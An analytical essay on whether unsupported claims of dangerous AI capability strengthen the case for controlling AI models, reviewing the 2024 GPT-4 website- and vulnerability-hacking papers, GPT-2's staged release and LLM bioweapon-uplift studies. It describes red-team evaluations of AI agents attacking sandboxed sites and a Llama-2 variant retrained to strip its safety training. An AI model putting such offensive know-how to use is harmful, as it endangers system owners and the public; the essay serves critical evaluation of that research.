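# Whether publishing unsupported claims of dangerous AI capability strengthens the case for controlling AI models

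## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer code and, with the right tools, run it. Whether people think these models can also break into computers affects how far they want governments or AI companies to limit who may build, release or use them. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could hack websites without human help. Soon afterwards, on 19 February 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf replied in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that publishing such research without the data behind it "reinforces the false narrative that AI models are dangerous for cyber security" and that somebody has to control them.

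Two months later the same group published a second paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which moved from practice websites to known flaws in real software. Rohlf (2024) replied on 21 April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, repeating his February sentence with two changes. He now wrote that such research "can reinforce" the narrative, rather than that it does, and he limited his denial to existing models, calling the narrative "simply not true of current state of the art models". The April version is much easier to defend, because anyone who holds it can accept that a 2026 model is dangerous without retracting anything about GPT-4.

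Rohlf has worked in cybersecurity since 2003, according to *Chris Rohlf*, his profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In June 2025, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduced him as a security engineer at Meta. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, so limits on such releases would fall on his employer. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of work on AI risk, paid for part of the February study, so that study had an interested backer too. Neither Rohlf's job nor the study's funding settles any question about GPT-4.

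Rohlf objects to control because he hopes AI will help defenders more than attackers. In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, Rohlf (2024) granted that a model able to find unknown flaws would serve both, but expected defenders to gain more because defence is currently the expensive side. In April he had gone further and put the defenders' potential gain at "orders of magnitude larger", but offered no measurement to support this.

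### The security terms

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a lock on a block of flats that opens with a bent hairpin. An *exploit* is the means of using that weakness, in this case the hairpin and the technique for turning it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines vulnerability more broadly in its glossary to include weaknesses in procedures, such as a caretaker leaving the key under the mat.

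The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database is a public catalogue of known software flaws. Each entry, called a *CVE*, has a number and a short description. A similar entry for a front door might read "this make of lock opens without a key." Many entries don't explain how to exploit the flaw, which for the door would mean explaining how to open the lock with a hairpin.

By the time a software flaw appears in a public listing, the vendor has usually released a patch, but users are often slow to install it. A flaw that is public but not yet patched on a particular system is a *one-day* vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the vendor does not, so the vendor has had zero days to prepare. Attacking through a zero-day is generally harder, because somebody has to find the flaw first.

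A chatbot can explain how to bend a hairpin, but a person has to bend it. An *agent* is a language model that can take actions itself because it is connected to tools such as a web browser or a terminal (the window in which one types commands to a computer). It can try something, use the result to choose the next step, and continue with nobody guiding it. Fang and colleagues put the code needed to build one at as few as 85 lines.

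Suppose the agent is a robot that opens the front door in ten minutes. Whether the residents should worry depends on the *baseline*, meaning what existing tools, or people without the AI, can achieve on the same door. If a cheap set of lock picks opens it in thirty seconds, the robot may be well engineered, but the flats are about as safe as before. Rohlf warns against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". One of his complaints in February was that the paper had no baseline, because it never compared GPT-4 with sqlmap or Burp, older programs that already automate many of the same attacks.

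*Marginal risk* is the danger that the robot adds to what burglars could already do. It depends only loosely on the robot's skill. A robot that fails nineteen times in twenty may still add a great deal of risk if a gang can send out ten thousand in a night. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this point about software agents, which can attack thousands of targets and profit from a small success rate. A fairly capable system may also add only limited risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes tests of leading models as assistants for cyber tasks. The models complied with most requests and were moderately accurate, but the researchers rated the risk from this use as only moderate because the help gave an attacker little practical advantage.

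A model's *weights* are the numbers set by its training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines. Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that after such a release, nobody can withdraw all the copies or make sure that every copy gets a safety update.

### Four claims in one sentence

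Rohlf's charge is a single sentence, but it contains four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The published evidence for the danger is weak.
2. People believe the claim and repeat it anyway.
3. Their belief moves policy or public opinion toward control of AI models.
4. That control is unwarranted.

To judge the evidence, someone has to read the papers closely and try to repeat the experiments. Rohlf did some of this, but he didn't have the prompts because the researchers had withheld them.

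Evidence that people believed or repeated the claims would appear in the press and on social media. The Stack's *LLMs autonomously hack nada*, a trade-press article on the April paper, reported a few excited reactions alongside Rohlf's objection. Robert Grossman, an entrepreneur and hacker, predicted on X that language models would become the choice of sophisticated attackers. Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, shared the paper with a sarcastic remark that nobody could have seen this coming. Yoran's security background fits poorly with Rohlf's explanation of the February hype, which he had blamed on AI people who do not know security. But two posts are weak evidence that anyone else believed the paper.

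Influence on policy is harder to establish, since lawmakers read many things and seldom act for one reason. Fang and colleagues hoped that the makers of both open and closed models would "carefully consider release policies", which is a request for control by companies, not for a law. Their paper could lead to a statute only through other people. In other cases, part of that process is easy to see. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its most capable model at cyber tasks. In a briefing titled *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS cited Anthropic's own assessments along with independent ones and told policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk "requiring urgent action". This shows a capability claim turning into a policy demand, but not a government acting on that demand.

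Whether control is warranted does not depend on why people favour it. A government might have good reasons to restrict a model but cite a bad paper instead, and a restriction might be foolish even if no paper influenced it. "Strengthening the case for control" can therefore mean adding to the reasons for control or making it more popular. An unsupported claim may make control more popular without adding to the reasons for it. It may also backfire if people notice the exaggeration and stop listening to better-founded warnings.

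### The reply

Rohlf's opponents can answer that researchers have to study misuse before it is common, because defences take time to build, attackers won't wait for the research to be finished, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Evidence at that stage is bound to be thin, since it would have to come from the attacks everybody hopes to prevent. If researchers published only proven dangers, they would publish after the damage was done.

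*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes an extreme version of this argument. It holds that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders must build offensive agents themselves to predict them. Policy writers call the same idea the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2025 safety report's description of the dilemma, which is that early action may turn out useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to mitigate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe.

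The argument is that even if the evidence is weak, that is no reason to wait. This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty but a poor one to someone who asks for a baseline, because researchers can run sqlmap on the same websites as easily in an early study as in a later one.

### Unsupported, false and overstated

Rohlf's sentence combines two complaints, that the data are missing and that the narrative is false. He argued for the first at length. An *unsupported claim* is one that goes beyond the evidence published for it, and it may still be true. If a neighbour says that the front door is easy to force but refuses to show anyone how, the residents have learned very little about the lock, and they would be unwise to conclude that it is sound.

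Poor tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks overstate a model's cyber skill if the model saw the test questions during training, and understate it if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

Claims can also gain support later. In August 2025 Rohlf himself wrote, in CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, that leading models could generate exploits for simple web flaws, though the models were generally less precise and reliable with more complex exploits. In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built 8 working exploits on its own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites several independent benchmarks on which the leading models find flaws in real code and develop exploits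 for them. The general claim that AI models can hack now has good evidence, but this evidence doesn't make up for the weaknesses of the 2024 papers, whose results concerned GPT-4.

One can also defend an experiment and object to the write-up. Fang and colleagues ran their agent on about 50 live websites. It found one flaw, on a site that recorded no personal information, and they reported that they had found no concrete harm. Yet in their conclusion they present the results as "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", meaning the most capable models of the day. Testing the agent on real websites was reasonable, but the outcome does not support that sentence. Rohlf allowed for this distinction. He assumed the researchers acted in good faith and, in April, welcomed academic work on the subject.

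### What "control" can mean

Rohlf's posts do not specify what sort of control he had in mind. The word covers limits set by governments and limits that companies set for themselves, and these range from mild to severe. From the weakest to the strongest, they run roughly as follows:

- Monitoring leaves everyone's access in place. The company that runs the model looks for abuse, blocks the accounts of known attackers and uses automatic filters to catch requests for, say, malicious software.
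- Reporting duties oblige developers to tell a government or the public about test results, or about incidents in which a model failed or someone misused it.
- Restricted access means that only chosen organisations can use a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it first released to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.
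- Limits on open weights forbid a developer to publish certain models for download, or attach conditions to publication.
- Export controls require government permission before a company supplies a model to particular countries or foreign users.
- Licensing requires a permit before anyone may build or release a model of a given kind.

The order is approximate, because an export control aimed at one country can leave most of the world unaffected, while a company that restricts access may exclude nearly everyone.

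Monitoring, one of the milder measures, works where a company runs the model on its own computers. But Bengio and colleagues observe that attackers with a capable open-weight model can move their activity offline, beyond any oversight. People who worry mainly about downloadable models will therefore find monitoring of little use and have a reason to consider stricter measures. Mistakes with those measures do more harm, because defenders use the same methods as attackers to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security.

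The more restrictive a measure is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A patchy study with no baseline may justify a company monitoring its accounts more closely, but it is a poor reason to forbid publication of a model or require a licence. Those measures need evidence of marginal risk, which a success rate alone does not provide. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026), a forum post on the Glasswing decision, applies that test to restricted access: Anthropic's argument for withholding the model depends on whether older models could already do largely the same things.

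## Earlier disputes over exaggerated threats, 2009 to 2023

Complaints like Rohlf's date back to at least 2009, when scholars were arguing over how American officials talked about the danger of computer attacks. In 2019 critics accused OpenAI of spreading fear about a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, and in 2023 the dispute was over open-weight models and biological weapons.

### Calling something a security threat

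In the 1990s a group of international relations scholars known as the Copenhagen School proposed a theory of what happens when someone in authority calls a problem a security threat, a process they named *securitization*. The speaker says that a danger threatens the existence of something that has to survive, usually the nation or the state, and asks for urgent action. If the audience agrees, the speaker can act faster and break rules that would normally apply. If the audience doesn't agree, the attempt fails, however serious the danger is. For example, a health minister who describes a flu outbreak as a burden on hospitals has to compete with other ministers for money, but may be able to close the borders by decree after persuading the country that the outbreak threatens its survival.

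*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) applied this theory to computers. Computer scientists had mostly discussed security as a matter of bugs and intruders, and governments do not suspend laws because of bugs. People who spoke of "cyber security" linked the same faults to the survival of the economy and the state. In a 1991 report, for instance, an American board of computer scientists warned that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb" and that "our luck will soon run out".

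In 1998 the Copenhagen School had considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and decided that they had little effect on other areas of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought events had made that judgement out of date. President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, President Bush had issued a national cyberspace strategy in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre had opened in Estonia after attacks on Estonian websites in 2007.

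Hansen and Nissenbaum also described how warnings in this field differ from others. The typical scenario is a long chain of failures, from the banks to the power grid to the army, of a kind that has never happened. They called this *hypersecuritization*. Officials make the scenario believable by connecting it to things people know, such as a virus on a home computer. Since few voters can judge the technical claims, an expert's policy recommendation can pass for neutral engineering.

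Barry Buzan, a member of the Copenhagen School, had defined hypersecuritization as a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated implies that the size of the real threat is known. There was no precedent for a national cyber disaster to measure warnings against. Without a precedent, a warning is easy to dismiss as overblown, but dismissing it looks reckless when the predicted catastrophe is large enough.

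Securitization theory therefore helps with only part of Rohlf's charge. An astronomer who truthfully reports an approaching asteroid securitizes it just as much as a charlatan who invents one. The theory can help show how a claim about AI hacking moved people toward supporting controls, but we need other evidence to judge whether the claim was true or the controls were wise.

### Threat inflation in cybersecurity

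Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, were willing to call a threat exaggerated. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They took the term *threat inflation* from political science, where it means elites stirring up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

Their model was the run-up to the Iraq War. In September 2002 The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The same day Vice President Cheney cited the story on television as evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme, in effect using the administration's own leak as independent confirmation. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment and were probably for rockets.

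Brito and Watkins found a similar lack of checkable evidence in two influential warnings about computer attacks. The first came from a commission that CSIS convened in 2008. Its members wanted the federal government to regulate cyberspace and wrote that America was losing a battle there. They cited cases of espionage and hundreds of thousands of daily probes of Defense Department computers by outsiders. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, which any amateur can do. Neither the probes nor the spying showed that an enemy could switch off the power grid.

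The second warning was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. They imagined an attack with burning refineries, derailed trains, a national blackout and several thousand dead, and wrote that a hostile state could do this "today, in fifteen minutes". Most of their checkable evidence concerned *denial-of-service* attacks, in which many hijacked computers send a website more requests than it can handle. Such an attack can make a stock exchange's website unreliable for a few hours, but it can't derail a train. Clarke and Knake also linked two real blackouts to malicious software or hackers. The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast had ruled out malicious software, and three investigations of the 2007 blackout in Brazil had blamed dirt on the insulators.

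The general press was less sceptical than the security press. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal, citing only anonymous intelligence officials, reported on its front page that foreign hackers had got into the power grid. The New York Times later mentioned that article in an approving review of *Cyber War*. Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, another Mercatus paper, described such disaster scenarios as a "key rhetorical tactic" and assessed them against military history and research on how societies cope with disasters.

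Clarke and Knake argued that the best evidence was secret. They asked how anyone could convince people of a problem "when there is no evidence you can give them". Brito and Watkins agreed that the government classified too much, but after Iraq they were unwilling to take officials' word for what the files contained. They asked for evidence like Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that had sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Outside experts had analysed its code, so nobody had to trust an unnamed official. Still, Brito and Watkins treated Stuxnet as a single example, which proved that such weapons could exist but did not show how likely a national blackout was.

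*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gave the main reply. It compared attempted computer intrusions to someone rattling a doorknob thousands of times a day, a sign that the house is in a bad neighbourhood. It noted that governments rely on experts when they fund counter-espionage, without a public count of foreign spies, and recommended the same approach to computer attacks. It also argued that anything that can fail by accident can be made to fail deliberately, so the 2003 blackout was a warning even though no hacker caused it. It conceded that defence contractors had rushed into the field for the money, but said researchers had described the problem long before then.

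The last point is correct, and it also applies to Rohlf's employer and Open Philanthropy. The blackout argument is weaker. An accident shows that a grid can collapse, but not that an attacker knows how to cause the collapse by hacking. Better evidence came in December 2015, when hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The attack was far smaller than the fifteen-minute catastrophe Clarke and Knake described, but it showed that hackers could cause a blackout.

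### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, said the company was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

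Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine The Gradient, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. He argued that fake photographs had done limited harm because everyone knew Photoshop existed, and that people would likewise learn to distrust machine-written text if they could see what the model did.

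OpenAI withheld the model on the grounds that it was dangerous, so critics and other outsiders could not test how dangerous it was. Rohlf would face the same problem in 2024. OpenAI did publish samples of the model's writing, some of them impressive, but without a baseline to compare them with. Propagandists could already hire people to write false news, and the announcement did not compare the model with a cheap human writer.

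OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-sized copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding the full version.

With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. In a survey by its partners at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August.

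The absence of misuse can't show much about whether the full model's danger was imaginary or the precaution worked, because few people had that model for most of the period. The Cornell scores are more useful. The August version was already public and scored nearly as well for convincingness, so by the autumn, withholding the full model protected people from very little. OpenAI had no such figures in February, and it obtained them partly because it had delayed the release.

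### Open-weight models and biological weapons

The 2023 dispute began with a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to start a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had suggested four viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. The journal Science ran a news story on the exercise. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, the reports that followed helped bring the subject to leaders' attention. That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, the governments at his AI safety summit signed a declaration mentioning catastrophic harm, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI.

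Some of the same researchers, at MIT and the pandemic-preparedness nonprofit SecureBio, then ran a more elaborate test. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. The participants played bioterrorists who were open about their intentions, and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so a real release would probably die out.

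Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Outside developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to ignore that training, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. Base refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics.

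To score the conversations, the researchers privately wrote out several routes to the virus and listed the key information each required. No participant collected everything for any route, though one came very close. The researchers could get Spicy to supply all of it in under an hour, but they already knew which of its answers to ignore. They concluded from this that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

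The experiment is a good test of how much protection the safeguards gave. Retraining the model to remove them cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train the original, so anyone who wanted Llama-2 without safeguards could have it. But the experiment compared two language models, and participants could also search the web. There was no group with only internet access, so the results don't show how much of the participants' progress came from Llama-2. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they were claiming only that a model helps people find and understand the information faster, not that it was otherwise unobtainable. That claim is reasonable, and an internet-only group with the same time limit would have tested it.

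They also withheld most of the chat logs to avoid helping a real attacker, but offered access to readers with a legitimate interest. In the same paper they proposed a law that would make developers liable for any catastrophe above a set size that resulted from the release or theft of their models' weights. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable regardless of fault, much as the owners of nuclear plants are for accidents.

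### The audit and the reply

Late in 2023 a pseudonymous critic checked how far such research supported policy by following up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. The critic counted a source as evidence only if it showed both that a model offered something people could not easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information, rather than, say, the difficulty of the laboratory work, stopped people from making biological weapons.

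None of the cited sources passed the test. Some were background on AI and chemistry. One was a statement by Anthropic that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would. This was the right comparison, but Anthropic had published only its conclusion. The most relevant experiment was the MIT classroom exercise, and several of the other citations led back to it. The critic found the paper by Gopal and colleagues no better, and called this line of work more advocacy than science. Open Philanthropy had funded much of it, and the critic suspected that it was getting the results it wanted.

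The criticism of the evidence holds up well. The suspicion about the funder is much weaker, because researchers who prefer alarming topics would produce the same pattern without anyone paying for a conclusion. The critic also overlooked a footnote stating that the policy paper did not claim existing models were too risky. When readers pointed this out, the critic admitted giving too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper made factual claims about an indefinite future while recommending action soon.

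One of the researchers behind the Llama-2 test replied in a personal capacity. The researcher conceded that a search-engine group would have made the study considerably more rigorous, that the team had discussed including one and decided against it, and that the study did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the researcher still defended the case about future models, arguing that a good model works like a cheap expert tutor. The researcher asked whether sceptics would bet that such tutors would have practically no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why they would expect no effect on weapons.

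The critic replied that banning open weights would remove little of the help available to a bioterrorist, because most of what a tutor could teach one is ordinary laboratory biology, which a commercial chatbot with safeguards will also explain to anyone who asks innocently. The critic also expected compulsory insurance to amount to a ban, because hardly anyone could afford to release a model under it.

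With the claim limited to future models, the experiment supports only a conditional conclusion. If a model can give dangerous help, publishing its weights makes that help public, because the safeguards can be removed for a few hundred dollars. The experiment could not show whether any model can give such help, because it tested Llama-2 without a control group.

### What controlled studies found

RAND, an American research institute, was already running a study that included the missing group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up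 to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's overall score as the geometric mean of its biological and operational feasibility scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with uneven scores gets a lower overall score this way than it would from an ordinary average. One that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 instead of 5.

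The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and all of these plans had serious flaws. Who was on the team seemed to matter more. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored highest, but it took its main ideas from the scientific literature, not the model.

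Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have lowered the scores by as much as 1.2 points or raised them by as much as 0.8. Unsupported claims can also be reassuring. Walsh (2024) objected that the announced conclusion, that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group, went further than a study of planning could support. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its results are weak evidence about a model without safeguards. The teams with the other model found it much more willing to answer, but they scored even lower than the teams with the first.

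By 2026 much better models had been tested, and the results differed by task. The models helped a lot with work at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

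*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest randomised trial so far of novices doing complex laboratory biology. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, it had 153 participants, and only 5 to 7 per cent completed the three core tasks, whether or not they had language models. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, but those with language models tended to get further through the steps.

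One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn through lab work and can't easily get from text. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given them wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which has warned about this risk since 2023, although RAND took part in the reanalysis.

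RAND itself has become more worried. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biology software, which might lower the expertise an attacker needs. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026). Those scientists already had training, and a count of worrying requests does not measure how much the model helped. As predicted, later models have helped novices more with work done on a computer, but nobody has yet shown that a novice with a 2026 model can finish the laboratory work.

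### Whether restrictions followed

In all these disputes, the people giving the warning withheld some of the evidence for respectable reasons. Officials cited secrecy, OpenAI cited misuse of its model, and the biologists feared instructing a terrorist. These reasons may have been sincere, but outsiders still could not check the claims. The lack of a comparison with search engines or hired writers is harder to excuse, since publishing one would have endangered nobody.

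The consequences differed a good deal. The cyber warnings of 2008 to 2010 led to bills in Congress that would have regulated private networks, but none passed. After the Senate blocked a later version in 2012, President Obama settled for largely voluntary security standards. The bills were aimed at the possible victims of an attack, such as power companies, whereas the AI proposals would restrict the makers of a tool.

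OpenAI restricted GPT-2 immediately, without any government involvement and before anyone had measured the risk, then lifted the restriction nine months later. A company can impose or reverse such a restriction quickly because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

The first government action came after the warnings about biology and was mild. Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A securitization theorist would note that a defence law let the president act without waiting for Congress. The order called for a study of open weights but did not restrict them. The study, published in July 2024, recommended against restrictions for the time being, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

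None of these three disputes is an example of weak evidence leading to a lasting legal restriction. Iraq is the frightening precedent because inflated claims did help bring about a drastic policy, but the government making those claims had already decided what it wanted to do. The scholars and companies who warned about AI before 2024 had no such power.

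## The GPT-4 hacking papers of 2024 and Rohlf's criticism

Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote both papers that Rohlf criticised and released a third in June 2024. The tasks got harder with each paper. In the April paper, GPT-4 could read a published description of each security flaw, but in the June paper it had no description.

### Practice websites

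For the February paper, Fang and colleagues built 15 websites, each with a flaw, and kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can't harm anyone else. Four of the flaws were forms of *SQL injection*. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases. A badly written login page pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, for example by making the database return every user's details. Other sites were open to *cross-site scripting* (XSS), in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, or to *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), which makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

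The agent was GPT-4 with a web browser, a terminal, a way to run Python code and six public documents about web hacking. The researchers prompted it to be creative, to follow promising strategies through and to try something new when they failed. They didn't tell it which flaw a site had. It got five attempts at each site, with ten minutes for each. The researchers counted a site as hacked if any attempt reached a goal set in advance, such as stealing private data. This score is called *pass at 5*.

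GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15 sites, or 73.3 per cent, and succeeded in 32 of its 75 attempts, or 42.7 per cent. The results look less even when grouped by the researchers' own ratings of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Sites | Sites hacked | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 15 | 11 | 32 of 75 (43%) |

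GPT-4 hacked each of the two hard sites only once in five attempts. One of those successes was impressive for a model of the time. That site returned no error messages, so the agent had to work out the structure of the database by blind probing before it could find a username and password.

GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, hacked one site, and the eight open-weight models hacked none. Fang and colleagues called this a "scaling law" and linked it to earlier work on how abilities grow with a model's size. The open-weight results don't fit that pattern very well. The best of the eight was OpenChat 3.5, which has 7 billion parameters and tried the right attack about a quarter of the time. Llama-2-70B, ten times as large, was among the models that struggled even to use the tools.

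GPT-4 did much worse on the live websites, finding a single XSS flaw across about 50 of them. The researchers had left out sites that looked secure and favoured old ones that looked neglected. Nobody knows how many of these sites had a flaw to find, so one in 50 isn't directly comparable with 73 per cent, but it is still a poor result on sites chosen because they were likely to be weak. Rohlf went too far, though, when he wrote that the flaw was not exploitable, because the researchers reported only that they had found no concrete harm.

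### Published flaws in real software

In April, Fang and colleagues moved on to one-day vulnerabilities. They collected 15, of which 14 came from the CVE catalogue and affected programs that included WordPress plugins, a ticket-booking system and *runc*, which runs other software in isolated containers. The other, ACIDRain, makes an online shop's database process requests incorrectly by sending several at almost the same moment. Thieves had used a version of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers set up the vulnerable programs in a sandbox and let the agent read the CVE descriptions.

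GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 86.7 per cent, and succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open-weight models exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so it couldn't have memorised them, and it exploited 9 of those.

The researchers blamed one of the two failures on a web interface the agent couldn't navigate. For the other, they thought the flaw's detailed description, which was in Chinese, might have confused the agent. That explanation is doubtful, because Rohlf asked GPT-4 about the Chinese text and it explained the flaw in detail.

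Without the descriptions, the agent's score fell to 1 in 15. It still identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. They also reported that GPT-4 had identified 55.6 per cent of the flaws published after its training data ended. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6 per cent, although five out of nine does. The error is small, but readers can't correct it without the logs.

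### What 87 per cent means

Both papers use pass at 5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, as a main score because an attacker who fails four times and succeeds on the fifth has still got in. This is fair so long as failed attempts do the attacker little harm and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, but it gives higher numbers than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass at 5 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That is about 50 per cent when *p* is 13 per cent, and 92 per cent when *p* is 40 per cent, the April rate.

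The formula predicts a score of 92 per cent for the April agent and 94 for the February agent, but they got 87 and 73. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally hard. In February, though, GPT-4 succeeded every time on two sites and never on four others, and extra attempts make no difference on either kind of site. The 40 per cent figure estimates how the April agent would do on a single attempt. Fang and colleagues put the 87 per cent in their abstract but gave the 40 per cent only in the body of the paper.

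Fifteen flaws is also a small sample. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 98 per cent for 13 successes out of 15, and from about 45 to 92 per cent for February's 11 out of 15. Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because they treat the flaws as a random draw from some larger group. The April researchers could use only open-source software, and they dropped any flaw they couldn't reproduce. Rohlf suspected that this selection was central to why the result was misleading. A flaw that is easy to set up in a laboratory may well be easier than average to exploit, so 87 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of all published flaws that GPT-4 could exploit.

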